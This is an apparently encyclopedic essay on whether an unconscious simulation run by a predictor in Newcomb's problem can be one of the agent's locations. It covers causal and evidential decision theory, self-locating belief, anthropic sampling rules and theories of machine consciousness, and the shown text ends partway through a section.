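# Whether an unconscious simulation of an agent can be one of that agent's locations

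## How a predictor's simulation raises the question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Some of its hardest cases involve a predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent has chosen. A predictor can make this forecast by simulating the agent's reasoning step by step on a computer. The same train of thought then occurs twice, once in the simulation and once in the agent being predicted (the original), and an agent partway through it may be unable to tell which of the two it is. Several writers have argued that this uncertainty changes what the agent should do. They assume that the agent could turn out to be the simulation. It is less settled whether this holds when nothing in the simulation is conscious, and the answer depends on what makes a place in the world a possible location for an agent.

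### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nobody can now change the contents.

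| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom row pays $1,000 more, which looks like a conclusive reason to take both boxes. Yet almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million. People disagree about which to choose and tend not to change their minds. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner published Nozick's count of the letters *Scientific American* readers had sent in about the problem. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while most of the rest rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent.

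The two answers correspond to two theories of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news. EDT scores an act by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability given that one performs the act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then scores $1,000,000 × R, and two-boxing scores $1,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R). One-boxing scores higher whenever R is above 0.5005, so EDT favors it even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

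Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In David Lewis's 1981 formula, one of several described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent considers the ways the things it cares about might depend causally on its act, and weights each by how likely it is, without first supposing that it will do one thing or the other. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box do not depend causally on the act. If p is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the million is already there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p.

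Nozick used an example to show why good news is a poor guide to action. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and most people agree, since the son's choice of career cannot change whether he has the gene. Causal theorists likewise hold that choosing one box cannot affect whether the million dollars is there. One-boxers answer that their policy makes people rich, and causal theorists reply that the problem happens to reward an irrational act.

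The causal argument assumes that the agent knows its choice comes after the box is filled. Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, described a case in which the agent does not know this. The predictor sometimes fills the box based on a forecast and sometimes waits to see the choice first. A second forecaster, also very reliable, tells the agent that either it will take both boxes and the predictor will move after it, or it will take one box and the predictor has already moved. A causal reasoner who leans towards two boxes now has reason to think that its choice will determine the contents, which favours one box. If it leans towards one box, it has reason to think the contents are fixed, which favours two. Bostrom did not resolve the puzzle, but it shows that a causal reasoner who does not know whether its choice comes before or after the filling can no longer read the answer off the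 columns of the table. In Bostrom's case the agent is unsure when the predictor moves. A simulation produces the same doubt by leaving the agent unsure which of two choosers it is.

### Not knowing where one is

Philosophers call this kind of doubt self-locating uncertainty. It means not knowing which of several places in a known world is one's own, and it can remain even when one knows everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one throws down manna and the other thunderbolts, but still do not know which god they are.

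The case closest to the predictor's simulation comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The message says that the Force has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate's experiences always match his, including the experience of reading this message. If the duplicate does not act in the way that corresponds to surrendering, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil does not care about the welfare of duplicates, but he cannot tell whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, since both are in exactly the same state of mind. Elga concludes that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely, which gives him a strong reason to surrender to avoid being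 tortured.

Elga uses a biased coin to argue that credence should be divided evenly. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads and no bearing on the duplication. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al. Elga argues that it should also be 10% if Al learns instead that either the coin fell heads and he is Al, or it fell tails and he is the duplicate. Al would know the same thing if the researchers had used the coin to decide which of the two men to wake, and waking up under that arrangement would give him no evidence about the coin. Elga grants that this step is controversial. If it holds, "heads and I am Al" has a 10% probability whether the only alternative is "tails and I am Al" or "tails and I am the duplicate", so those two alternatives must be equally probable. Since the coin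 is irrelevant to who he is, being Al and being the duplicate must also be equally probable.

Al is uncertain between locations, which are places where, for all the agent can tell, it might be. In this literature, a location is ordinarily an individual at a time within a possible world. Elga defines it this way, and the encyclopedia uses the same triple of world, time and individual. In *What Are Centered Worlds?*, Liao (2012) compared two accounts of what fixes an agent's position in a world. One uses a set of space-time coordinates, and the other uses a persisting person together with a time. He found counterexamples to each, such as two individuals who occupy the same region, or a time traveller who is present twice at one moment. Neither account mentions experience, and even unconscious things such as stones have space-time coordinates.

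The usual definition of a location doesn't include consciousness, but experience does appear in related accounts. Liao describes the marked spot as a perspective within a world. Elga's rule of equal credence, the best-known rule for dividing credence among locations, covers only locations whose occupants are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and with experiences that feel the same. This difference between the definition and the rule doesn't matter in Dr. Evil's case, because his duplicate is flesh and blood and nobody doubts that he is conscious. It does matter when a computer simulates somebody's reasoning, because the simulation may not be conscious.

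### The argument from simulation

More than one person put the two puzzles together. In a footnote to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) says that he wrote a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the argument on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger who signed as "Count Iblis" followed in December. Others have since found it independently. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, reconstructs it, and Neal pointed out the precedents in the comments. It is surprising that the idea took so long to appear, since Nozick's 1974 restatement already has a visitor from another planet who measures the state of our brains, and Lewis wrote in 1979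 that the best way to predict him would be to make a replica of him and watch what it did. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds it strange that Lewis and others could describe such a predictor without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

The argument begins with a conclusion that Aaronson and Neal share: near-perfect prediction requires a detailed simulation of the agent and the room around it. Aaronson imagines an agent who bases the choice on an obscure private memory. The agent recalls a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts the letters in the three names, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson reasons that a predictor who can foresee this can foresee anything else about the agent. He calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would yield the solution to a whole class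 of others. Neal's examples are more ordinary. The choice might depend on a memory that happens to surface, or on a pencil lead that breaks in the middle of a calculation.

This general claim is open to doubt. Wolfgang, a commenter on Aaronson's post, objected that the predictor needs to get only one choice right, and that a small part of the brain might determine that choice. Another commenter pointed out that real people cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their past. Neal doubts that such a simulation is feasible for humans, since quantum mechanics forbids an exact copy of a brain's state and some people's decisions may depend on very fine details. But the argument requires only that this particular predictor uses a simulation and that the agent knows it, which is how Neal sets up the case in 2026.

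The order of events is then as follows.

1. The predictor scans the original.
2. The predictor runs the scan forward, faster than real time, in a simulated room with simulated boxes.
3. The simulation deliberates and makes a choice.
4. The predictor fills the real opaque box, or leaves it empty, according to that choice.
5. The original enters the real room, deliberates and chooses.

Every cause here comes before its effect. The simulation's choice at step 3 affects what the predictor puts in the box, but the original's choice at step 5 comes too late to do so. The deliberation at both steps is the same in every detail the deliberator could check, including the conviction that the predictor has already acted. A deliberating agent therefore cannot rule out that it is at step 3, and if it is, taking one box will cause the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box.

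Some readers of the forum post thought this relied on backward causation, which CDT does not allow. Neal answered that the simulation and the original are two people making two decisions, and that uncertainty about which of them one is poses no more of a problem for causal reasoning than uncertainty about whether one is a famous person's grandchild or great-grandchild. Nozick had argued for two-boxing on the grounds that a friend who could see inside both boxes would surely advise taking both. Neal replies that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one.

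One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent in that problem is supposed to know that the box is already full or empty. Neal partly agrees. He holds that if this knowledge is part of the definition, a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction cannot exist, so there is nothing to solve. If the simulated version counts as a Newcomb problem, CDT and EDT give the same answer.

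### What the choice is worth

Neal's payoff table has four columns, one for each combination of who the agent is and what its counterpart does. Each entry is the amount the original receives.

| | You are the original; the simulation took one | You are the original; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the original takes one | You are the simulation; the original takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
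| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The left half is the ordinary Newcomb table, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the simulation did. On the right, one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 whatever the original goes on to do. Neither act is better across the whole table, so CDT has to weigh the halves by the agent's credence of being in each. Neal puts that at one half, which is also what Elga's rule would give for two deliberators whose experiences match. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

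½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

The predictor's accuracy does not affect CDT's gain from one-boxing, because the gain in each half of the table is the same whatever the counterpart does. EDT also favours one-boxing, by $999,000 × R, which is about twice CDT's gain when the predictor is near-perfect. Neal explains that the gain doubles because CDT counts the effects of a single choice, but there are two choosers. If both take one box instead of two, the original gains 2 × $499,500.

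Even odds are far more than the causal argument needs. Let c be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. One-boxing has the better expected effects when

c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which is to say when c is greater than 1/1001, a little under a tenth of one per cent. An agent who is 99% sure of being the original still does better by taking one box, by $10,000 − $990 = $9,010 in expectation. The threshold comes from the stakes (with $10,000 in the opaque box it would be 1/11), but with Newcomb's usual figures a causal reasoner has to be very nearly certain that it is not the simulation before two-boxing is right. Doubts about whether a simulation could be conscious would have to be strong indeed to bring c that low.

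The result is less secure when the predictor runs several simulations. Neal considers three, with the predictor going by the majority. A simulated agent's choice then makes a difference only when the other two disagree. If each takes one box with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and since three of the four deliberators are simulations, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

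−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

When p is 1, this comes to −$250. An agent certain that all its counterparts will one-box has a causal reason to take both boxes, since two votes are enough to fill the box without it. Neal's solution is for the agent to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983, at which the two acts have equal expected value. This is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal uses this trivial gain to argue against the idea that the original and its simulations are one person who necessarily makes one choice. In his version of the argument, they are separate agents, each uncertain which it is and responsible only for what its own choice causes.

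### Why the simulation would care

In all these calculations, the money goes to the original. The simulation gets nothing, and the predictor will presumably switch it off once it has chosen, so a selfish simulation in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the outcome. In Dr. Evil's predicament, the duplicate is the one who faces torture, so even a selfish duplicate has reason enough to act. The argument for one-boxing must therefore also assume that the agent, if it is the simulation, cares what the original receives.

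Everyone who has put the argument forward has made this assumption, some more comfortably than others. Aaronson stated it only when a commenter pressed him, saying that the agent's goal is by assumption to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* notes that the argument could fail at this assumption, but adds that one would at least want to design an agent this way. Neal says that without the assumption, the agent should decide as though it were the original, because if it is the simulation, its choice affects nothing it cares about. That brings back the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which CDT recommends taking two boxes and EDT one.

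Neal thinks an indifferent simulation would be bizarre, because its thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and it is never sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because it would require a concern for "me" that excludes people who closely resemble me. Since who I am changes from minute to minute, that concern would also exclude my future self, leaving an egoist with no one to care about.

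This last argument seems too quick. My self of tomorrow resembles me, but it also develops from me and will inherit what I think and do today. The original inherits nothing from the simulation except the contents of a box. An egoist could consistently care about successors and not about lookalikes. Still, the argument works even if the simulation cares only a little about the original. Suppose the agent, if it is the simulation, values a dollar in the original's hands at only a fraction k of a dollar in its own. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, one-boxing is better as long as k is greater than 1/1000. For some goals, the issue doesn't arise. Neal's 2006 paper mentions an agent who always meant to give the money to a worthy charity. Such an agent wants the charity to have the million just as much if it is the simulation as if it is the original.

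### Where consciousness enters

When Neal stated the argument in 2006, he added in brackets that the simulation will create another conscious being *if* one accepts a functionalist view of consciousness. Functionalism is the view that a system is conscious because of how its states work together, whatever it is made of. The 2026 paper explicitly assumes this view. Neal relies on functionalism to conclude that the simulation is conscious, so the agent could be the simulation, and that its experience is just like the original's, so the agent can't tell by introspection which of the two he is. In a note he allows that someone who thinks the simulation would be a zombie, a being that processes information as a conscious one does but has no experience, will know that he is not the simulation.

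Aaronson reaches the same conclusion from a definition on which "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He says that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. The definition does not mention consciousness, though his agent wonders whether its *thoughts* are its own or the predictor's. Neal's and Aaronson's arguments lead to the same advice when the simulation is conscious. Without consciousness, Neal's argument loses a premise, while Aaronson's still holds if we take his definition literally.

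A model here means anything the predictor uses to work out the agent's choice, including a simulation. A model might lack experience for more than one reason, and one is that it is made of the wrong material. Suppose that consciousness requires living tissue, and that the predictor's computer runs the agent's deliberation on silicon. The computer carries out each step of the reasoning in order and ends with a choice, but nobody feels anything. Those who think this possible deny substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could run on different materials.

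The model might also be the wrong kind of process. Most of Neal's 2026 paper concerns a predictor that simulates nobody. It sorts people into categories and forecasts each person's choice from how others in the same category have chosen. In his example, a town was settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the predictor reaches 80% accuracy from something like church membership, library loans or bowling scores. This predictor runs a statistical calculation, not the townsman's deliberation, and Neal holds that CDT's usual advice to take both boxes is correct there. On Aaronson's blog, Wolfgang suggested an even simpler method. Once the simulation argument became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether a person had heard of it and accepted it. The hard cases are models that carry out some of the agent's reasoning and skip or approximate the rest.

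Finally, the predictor might never run its model. Another of Aaronson's commenters, Boaz, compared free choice to picking a circuit and then having to hand it over to the predictor. The predictor could run the circuit, or it could study the wiring and prove, in a few lines, that the output must be "one box". The predictor puts the million in the box either way, but with the proof nothing corresponds to step 3 in the order of events above. At no moment does a simulated agent weigh the options and choose, so it is hard to say *when* the agent would be if it were "in" the proof.

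These differences matter for the payoff table. If the predictor uses a proof or a table of categories, an agent can deny that it might be the model without mentioning consciousness, on the grounds that its reasoning does not take place there. The agent cannot use this argument for the silicon run, which lacks experience but carries out the agent's reasoning and reaches a choice that determines whether the box is filled.

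## The view that an agent can be only where there is experience

On the experience view, an agent can be located only where there is a conscious observer. If this view is correct, an agent facing the silicon run can still deny that it might be the model.

The case for the view starts with what an agent asks when it wonders where it is. Dr. Evil sees a room and a message in his hand. He starts from these experiences and asks which of the people having experiences like them he is, so a place where nobody is having any cannot be the answer. If the Philosophy Defense Force had put a waxwork in the replica base, Dr. Evil could have ruled out being the waxwork without investigating, because a waxwork has no experiences. On this view, an unconscious simulation is ruled out for the same reason, even though more happens inside it than inside a waxwork.

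A diary is a similar example that comes closer to reasoning. Suppose the agent once wrote down how it would think about Newcomb's problem, including its doubts, its changes of mind and its final decision to take one box. The predictor finds the diary and fills the opaque box according to the last line. The diary is written in the first person, sets out the reasoning in order, and determines what goes into the box. Yet nobody standing in front of the boxes wonders whether he is the diary. The natural explanation is that a diary has no point of view from which to wonder.

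One might reply that the diary is a bad comparison because it is static. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) relies on a similar distinction. It accepts that neither a static description of a brain nor a film of one is conscious, but argues that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right internal causal organisation, including the right responses to interference. If someone alters the simulation's memory halfway through, the rest of the run changes, whereas altering a sentence on page three of the diary leaves page four as it was. So the diary can't show that simulations lack experience. But a defender of the experience view can accept all of this, because it concerns only what might make a thing conscious. If the simulation's organisation brings experience with it, the simulation is a location. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why responding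 to interference, which even a thermostat does, should make a machine one of the agent's locations.

Running a simulation is also hard to distinguish from recording one. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Schneider and Olum, 2013) begins with a computer that simulates a brain by calculating each state from the one before. A second computer copies each state as the first produces it. One could exclude the copier because its states do not cause one another. But after copying a state, the copier could also calculate that state from a saved version of the previous one and write the result over the copy. The memory already held exactly those data, so it would be strange if overwriting them determined whether there was an observer. In another version, the first computer stores its states on magnetic tape for the copier to read later. If the copier's memory is then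 broken, first so that nothing can read it and then so that it stores nothing, the copier adds nothing to the tape, and perhaps the tape alone should count. A tape could even hold only the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the understanding that a program can rebuild each brain state from its number.

Schneider and Olum find no clear criterion for stopping anywhere along this slide, which troubles them deeply. The experience view gives a reason to stop where experience ends, but it doesn't specify where that is. Schneider and Olum themselves count only conscious agents, but this doesn't solve their problem, because they also assume that a faithful simulation of a brain's workings is conscious. The experience view explains why the diary is not a location, but deciding which machines can be locations also requires a theory of consciousness.

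### Why theories of self-location count observers

The two best-known rules for reasoning about one's place in the world are stated in terms of observers. Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, an agent should reason as if it were a random pick from all the observers in its reference class, meaning those similar enough to it that it could have been any of them. Under the self-indication assumption, an agent should treat its existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

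An example from physics shows why anyone would count observers. Schneider and Olum imagine a team that detects the Higgs particle, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that such data would turn up if there were no Higgs. In a large enough universe, millions of copies of the team run the same experiment, and some of them will see the signal even if the particle does not exist. Since somebody would see it either way, the useful evidence is that *we* saw it, and we can use that fact only by assuming that we are typical of the teams. This rule counts observers because the evidence consists of somebody's observation.

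A recent draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, states the self-sampling and self-indication rules exactly, calling locations "centers". Given that a world with n centers is actual, self-sampling gives each center a probability of 1/n. Self-indication gives each 1/N, where N is the number of centers in the most populous world under consideration. In less populous worlds, the remaining probability goes to a "null center", the possibility that the world is actual and the agent never exists in it. Learning "I exist" rules out the null centers, which is why it favours more populous worlds. In a note, Dogramaci and colleagues observe that Lewis's older definition of a center, a world with a time and a place, produces countless centers with nobody in them, whereas their own definition includes a person.

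The choice of reference class can change what an agent should believe. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, a machine tosses a fair coin. It puts a man in Room 1 whichever way the coin lands, and puts either a second man or a rock in Room 2 only if the coin lands heads. The man in Room 1 then learns which room he is in. If the machine would have put a second man in Room 2, self-sampling lowers the first man's credence in heads to one third, because he had an even chance of being in Room 1 if the coin landed heads and was certain to be there if it landed tails. If it would have put a rock there, his credence stays at one half.

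Bostrom excludes rocks because they cannot bet or be wrong, and because nobody could be unsure whether he was the man or the rock. Only the last of these reasons could exclude an unconscious simulation. The simulation does something very like betting, since it makes a choice with money at stake, and it can give a wrong answer. The point about being unsure excludes it only for someone who already thinks that being unsure requires experience. On the rival algorithm view, any place where the agent's decision algorithm runs counts as its location for the purpose of deciding, and betting is enough.

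### Whether an observer has to be conscious

Writers who define "observer" usually put consciousness into the definition. Schneider and Olum mean any conscious agent, though they remark that "thinker" might have been a better word. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes the widest reference class to be all conscious observers across space and time. Since humans are a small minority of the conscious animals on Earth, it proposes sampling by the quantity of conscious experience rather than counting each observer equally. An unconscious simulation would then get a probability of zero because it has no conscious experience. The physicist Don Page, quoted in Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, has a more technical reason. He wants a set of observations in which none is part of another, so that the probabilities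 add up properly, and the simplest way he knows to get one is to count everything an organism is aware of at once as a single observation.

The dispute about whether we live in a simulation uses the same assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers calls anything that would block the usual argument for the simulation hypothesis a "sim blocker", and he lists the impossibility of conscious, humanlike simulations as one. In reply, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that the main reasons given for thinking that minds don't depend on what they are made of are poor, and that this bears on whether we could be wholly simulated beings. Although they disagree about what machines can be like, neither seems to dispute that if nobody in a simulation is conscious, we are not in it.

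Tomasik objects to counting observers at all. He thinks there is only physics, and that "conscious" is a label our brains put on some of it, so a theory that needs a sharp boundary around observers relies on something that doesn't exist in nature. He asks whether a short program that prints one of its own variables is an observer, or whether two facing mirrors are. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that the universe doesn't know or care whether we are conscious. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of the self-indication assumption, likewise describes what counts as an observer as a question that has plagued the whole field.

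Some of these objections are less damaging than they sound. If it is vague who is conscious, then it is vague where an agent might be, but plenty of useful concepts are vague, and the mirrors are not a hard case. Hanson's remark is about how to describe the universe, which is a different problem from that of an agent wondering where it is. Tomasik's proposed replacement is more of a threat. He suggests that two agents are indistinguishable when neither can recognise that it is not the other in a way that affects what it does next. An unconscious simulation passes this test because it does whatever the original does. Defenders of the experience view have to reject the test and hold that credence should follow an agent's evidence, which could include its experience, even where the evidence makes no difference to its behaviour. They then have to explain how an agent could know that it is not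 a zombie.

*Antropocentric Bias* challenges this view in another way. In a well-known example, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one, and anybody who holds an emerald should bet on the later century. The paper replaces the people with coloured balls. The reasoning still works, because a green ball more probably came from the larger group, so sampling arguments don't need a population of observers. But in the ball version somebody asks where a ball came from, whereas in self-location the one asking is also the thing being located. The example gives no reason to think that I might be one of the balls.

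### The boxes when the simulation is a zombie

In the note where Neal allows for a zombie simulation, he adds that one should then view the prediction in the same way as one made by sorting people into categories, which means taking both boxes. He says that he will not argue for this position. An argument is not hard to construct:

1. The agent knows that it is conscious.
2. It knows that the simulation is not.
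3. It therefore knows that it is not the simulation, and c, its credence that it is, equals zero.
4. Only the half of the payoff table in which the agent is the original remains, and there two boxes pay $1,000 more whatever the simulation did.

Neal's reasoning about categories then applies here too. He asks the townsman to imagine learning every causal link between his background, his neighbours' past choices and the forecast. If he knew these links, taking both boxes would plainly be better. This is true whatever the links are, so taking both is also better when he does not know them. The links are simpler for a zombie simulation. The agent's brain state at the time of the scan leads to the run, which leads to the contents of the box. The same brain state separately leads to the agent's choice, which comes too late to affect what the scan recorded.

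One obvious difference is that a forecast from bowling scores includes nothing about what the townsman thinks in front of the boxes, while the simulation matches his thinking step by step. This makes the simulation far more accurate, but CDT's comparison does not depend on accuracy. Nor does matching his thinking mean that the simulation is affected by it. The footnote's causal reasoning therefore seems right.

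The view that an agent can be only where there is experience damages Neal's larger argument more than it first appears to. As long as near-perfect prediction requires a conscious simulation, the most embarrassing case for CDT never arises, the one where an agent following it turns down an almost certain million. An unconscious ("zombie") simulation brings that case back. Suppose the predictor is right 9,999 times in 10,000. One-boxers leave with $999,900 on average, and two-boxers with $1,100. An agent might reason, "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation, so I'll take both." But its simulation went through the same words and reached the same conclusion, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Neal doesn't need that answer, because he accepts functionalism, but anyone who holds the experience view and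 believes that accurate simulations can be zombies does need it.

### When the agent is not sure

In the argument for two boxes, the agent *knows* that the simulation is unconscious. Few people who doubt functionalism are that certain. Let f be the agent's credence that the simulation is conscious, with experiences that match its own. If it is, there are two places the agent might be, and if it isn't, there is one. Suppose the reference class contains only these deliberators. Self-sampling then divides f equally between the two places, so c = f/2. Self-indication also gives extra weight to the hypothesis with two observers, so c = f/(1 + f). If the simulation cares what the original receives, the gain from one-boxing follows from c as before.

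| Credence that the simulation is conscious | Gain from one box, self-sampling | Gain from one box, self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| 10% | $49,050 | $90,000 |
| 1% | $4,005 | $8,911 |
| 0.1% | −$500 | $0 |

The experience view therefore supports two-boxing only for an agent that is more than 99.8% sure that the simulation is unconscious on the self-sampling rule, or more than 99.9% sure on the self-indication rule. Someone with ordinary philosophical doubts is unlikely to be that sure. But if the opaque box would hold $10,000 instead of a million, the self-sampling threshold for f rises to about 18%, and a moderate sceptic about machine consciousness should take both boxes.

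The gap between the columns depends on the reference class. If the class also includes many other people, who exist whether or not the simulation is conscious, the self-sampling figures move towards the self-indication ones. The self-indication figures are odd in their own way, because an agent that starts with even odds on the simulation's being conscious ends up at two to one in favour merely from noticing that it exists, which seems like weak grounds for a conclusion in the philosophy of mind.

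### Consciousness as an input

If so much depends on f, it may be better for a theory of decision not to specify it. One proposal, from an online debate about decision theory, is for the theory to take a list of the conscious entities as an input and describe how to reason given any such list. If a philosopher later showed that the list was wrong, one could replace it without changing the rest of the theory.

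The proposal's defender keeps consciousness separate for several reasons. Functionalism is controversial, and a theory of choice should not assume it. A predictor might also forecast someone perfectly from high-level facts about them, without simulating them in enough detail to create a conscious being. And the number of simulations need not match the number of originals. If a million clones face the boxes and the predictor runs one simulation to forecast them all, the chance of being the simulation is about one in a million. The defender concludes that "you could be in a simulation" is best regarded as a useful pretence.

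The point about the clones is weaker than it looks, because the single simulation now fills a million boxes. Suppose there are M originals, and the simulation cares about all of them equally. One-boxing then gains

1/(M + 1) × M × $1,000,000 − M/(M + 1) × $1,000 = M/(M + 1) × $999,000.

The expected net gain from one-boxing is $499,500 for one original and almost $999,000 for a million. The amount the simulation controls makes up for the small chance of being the simulation. The defender is right only if the simulation cares about just one clone, because one-boxing then gains about $1 and costs about $1,000 in expectation.

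The critic, who is inclined to treat any means of predicting an agent as an instance of it, objects that the proposal requires a theory of consciousness before agents can make decisions. If decision theory considered only what depends on the agent's choice, it could stay neutral about consciousness. The critic also doubts the proposal's assumption that consciousness is a property that a lump of matter may freely have or lack. Whether a table is made of wood or metal should not affect a decision about what to do with the money on it, and whether an agent is made of carbon or silicon seems to the critic a similar detail. The critic also finds it unclear what could determine who is conscious if nothing in the theory of choice helps to do so. The critic compares the proposal to a computer program that calls someone else's library for "consciousness", and cannot see where the call would go.

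The defender replies that the critic has implicitly chosen a theory of consciousness too. The claim that whatever depends on my choice in the right way might be me is a very permissive functionalism. Anyone who favors that theory can use it as the input to the defender's approach, and the two approaches will then agree. The defender therefore thinks it unfair to call the critic's approach simpler, since it handles only one theory of consciousness and the defender's handles them all. The critic answers that permissive functionalism adds nothing to decision theory, which needs the notion of dependence anyway, while any other theory of consciousness would be an addition.

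The defender seems to have the stronger argument in the simulated Newcomb problem. There the list determines c, which goes into the expected-value formula, and the agent needs only a rough credence about the simulation, not a finished theory of consciousness. The defender's charge is less fair to a critic who talks only of dependence and makes no claim about where the agent might be, since that critic takes no position on who is conscious. The critic's worry is better founded when the predictor proves what the agent will do without running anything. Every plausible list leaves out the proof, so c is zero. The defender's theory would then need another way to answer whether the choice should still count for something in the prediction, which is a question about dependence.

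## Which of a predictor's models would be conscious

On the experience view, an agent who wonders whether it might be the predictor's model has to know whether running the model produces experiences like its own. That depends on the kind of model and on what makes something conscious. A predictor might emulate a human by simulating the brain step by step on an ordinary computer. It might copy an AI agent bit for bit and run the copy on the same kind of machine. Or it might use a shortcut, such as a proof or a statistical rule, that gives the right answer without following the agent's reasoning. Theories of consciousness differ most on the emulated human.

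### Substrate independence

People who expect an emulated human to be conscious usually rely on substrate independence. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) used it to argue that we are almost certainly simulated, unless civilisations like ours nearly always die out or lose interest before simulating their ancestors in large numbers. The argument works only if the simulated people are conscious.

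Bostrom assumes only that a computer would produce experience if it replicated the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for example down to individual synapses. He does not assume that this is a necessary truth, or that a program is conscious merely because it behaves like a human. Neurotransmitters and growth factors may matter a great deal, as long as they affect experience only by affecting the computation. He estimates from the number of synapses that emulating a brain takes 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Simulating everything that reaches the senses adds almost no computation by comparison, so a predictor that could simulate the brain could also simulate the room and the boxes.

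Bostrom mentions arguments for this assumption but does not give one. Chalmers (1995) gives one in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Suppose the assumption is false, and a robot could have exactly the functional organisation of a human brain yet feel nothing because it is made of silicon. Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation as its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. Now suppose someone replaces a man's neurons one at a time, each with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did, until only chips are left. His functional organisation never changes, so his behaviour never changes either, but he has lost all of his rich experience by the end.

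If someone's neurons were replaced one by one with chips, their experience might vanish all at once. Swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again could then switch a whole field of experience off and on, and no known law of nature contains such a sharp break. The experience might instead fade gradually. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe who is halfway through the replacements and at a basketball game. Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels the mildest twinge. He is conscious and thinks clearly, but he is wrong about everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. Chalmers considers both outcomes implausible and concludes that the experience stays the same. He offers this as a plausibility argument and grants that an opponent can still accept one of the odd outcomes.

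The argument works well against the view that silicon as such cannot support experience, but it does not quite settle whether the predictor's computer would be conscious. It assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that let only neurons, glia and similar materials have the required organisation. Also, the robot at the end of the process has one chip for each neuron, wired to its neighbours as the neuron was. An ordinary computer running an emulation has no such network of chips. Its processor works through the simulated neurons in turn and writes numbers to memory, and whether this gives it the same organisation is a further question.

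### What the theories imply about an emulated human

Functionalists hold that the emulation is conscious if it has the relevant organisation. Critics often answer that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. One reply, in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add. The storm example therefore proves little until we know whether simulating experience produces real experience, as simulating addition produces real addition.

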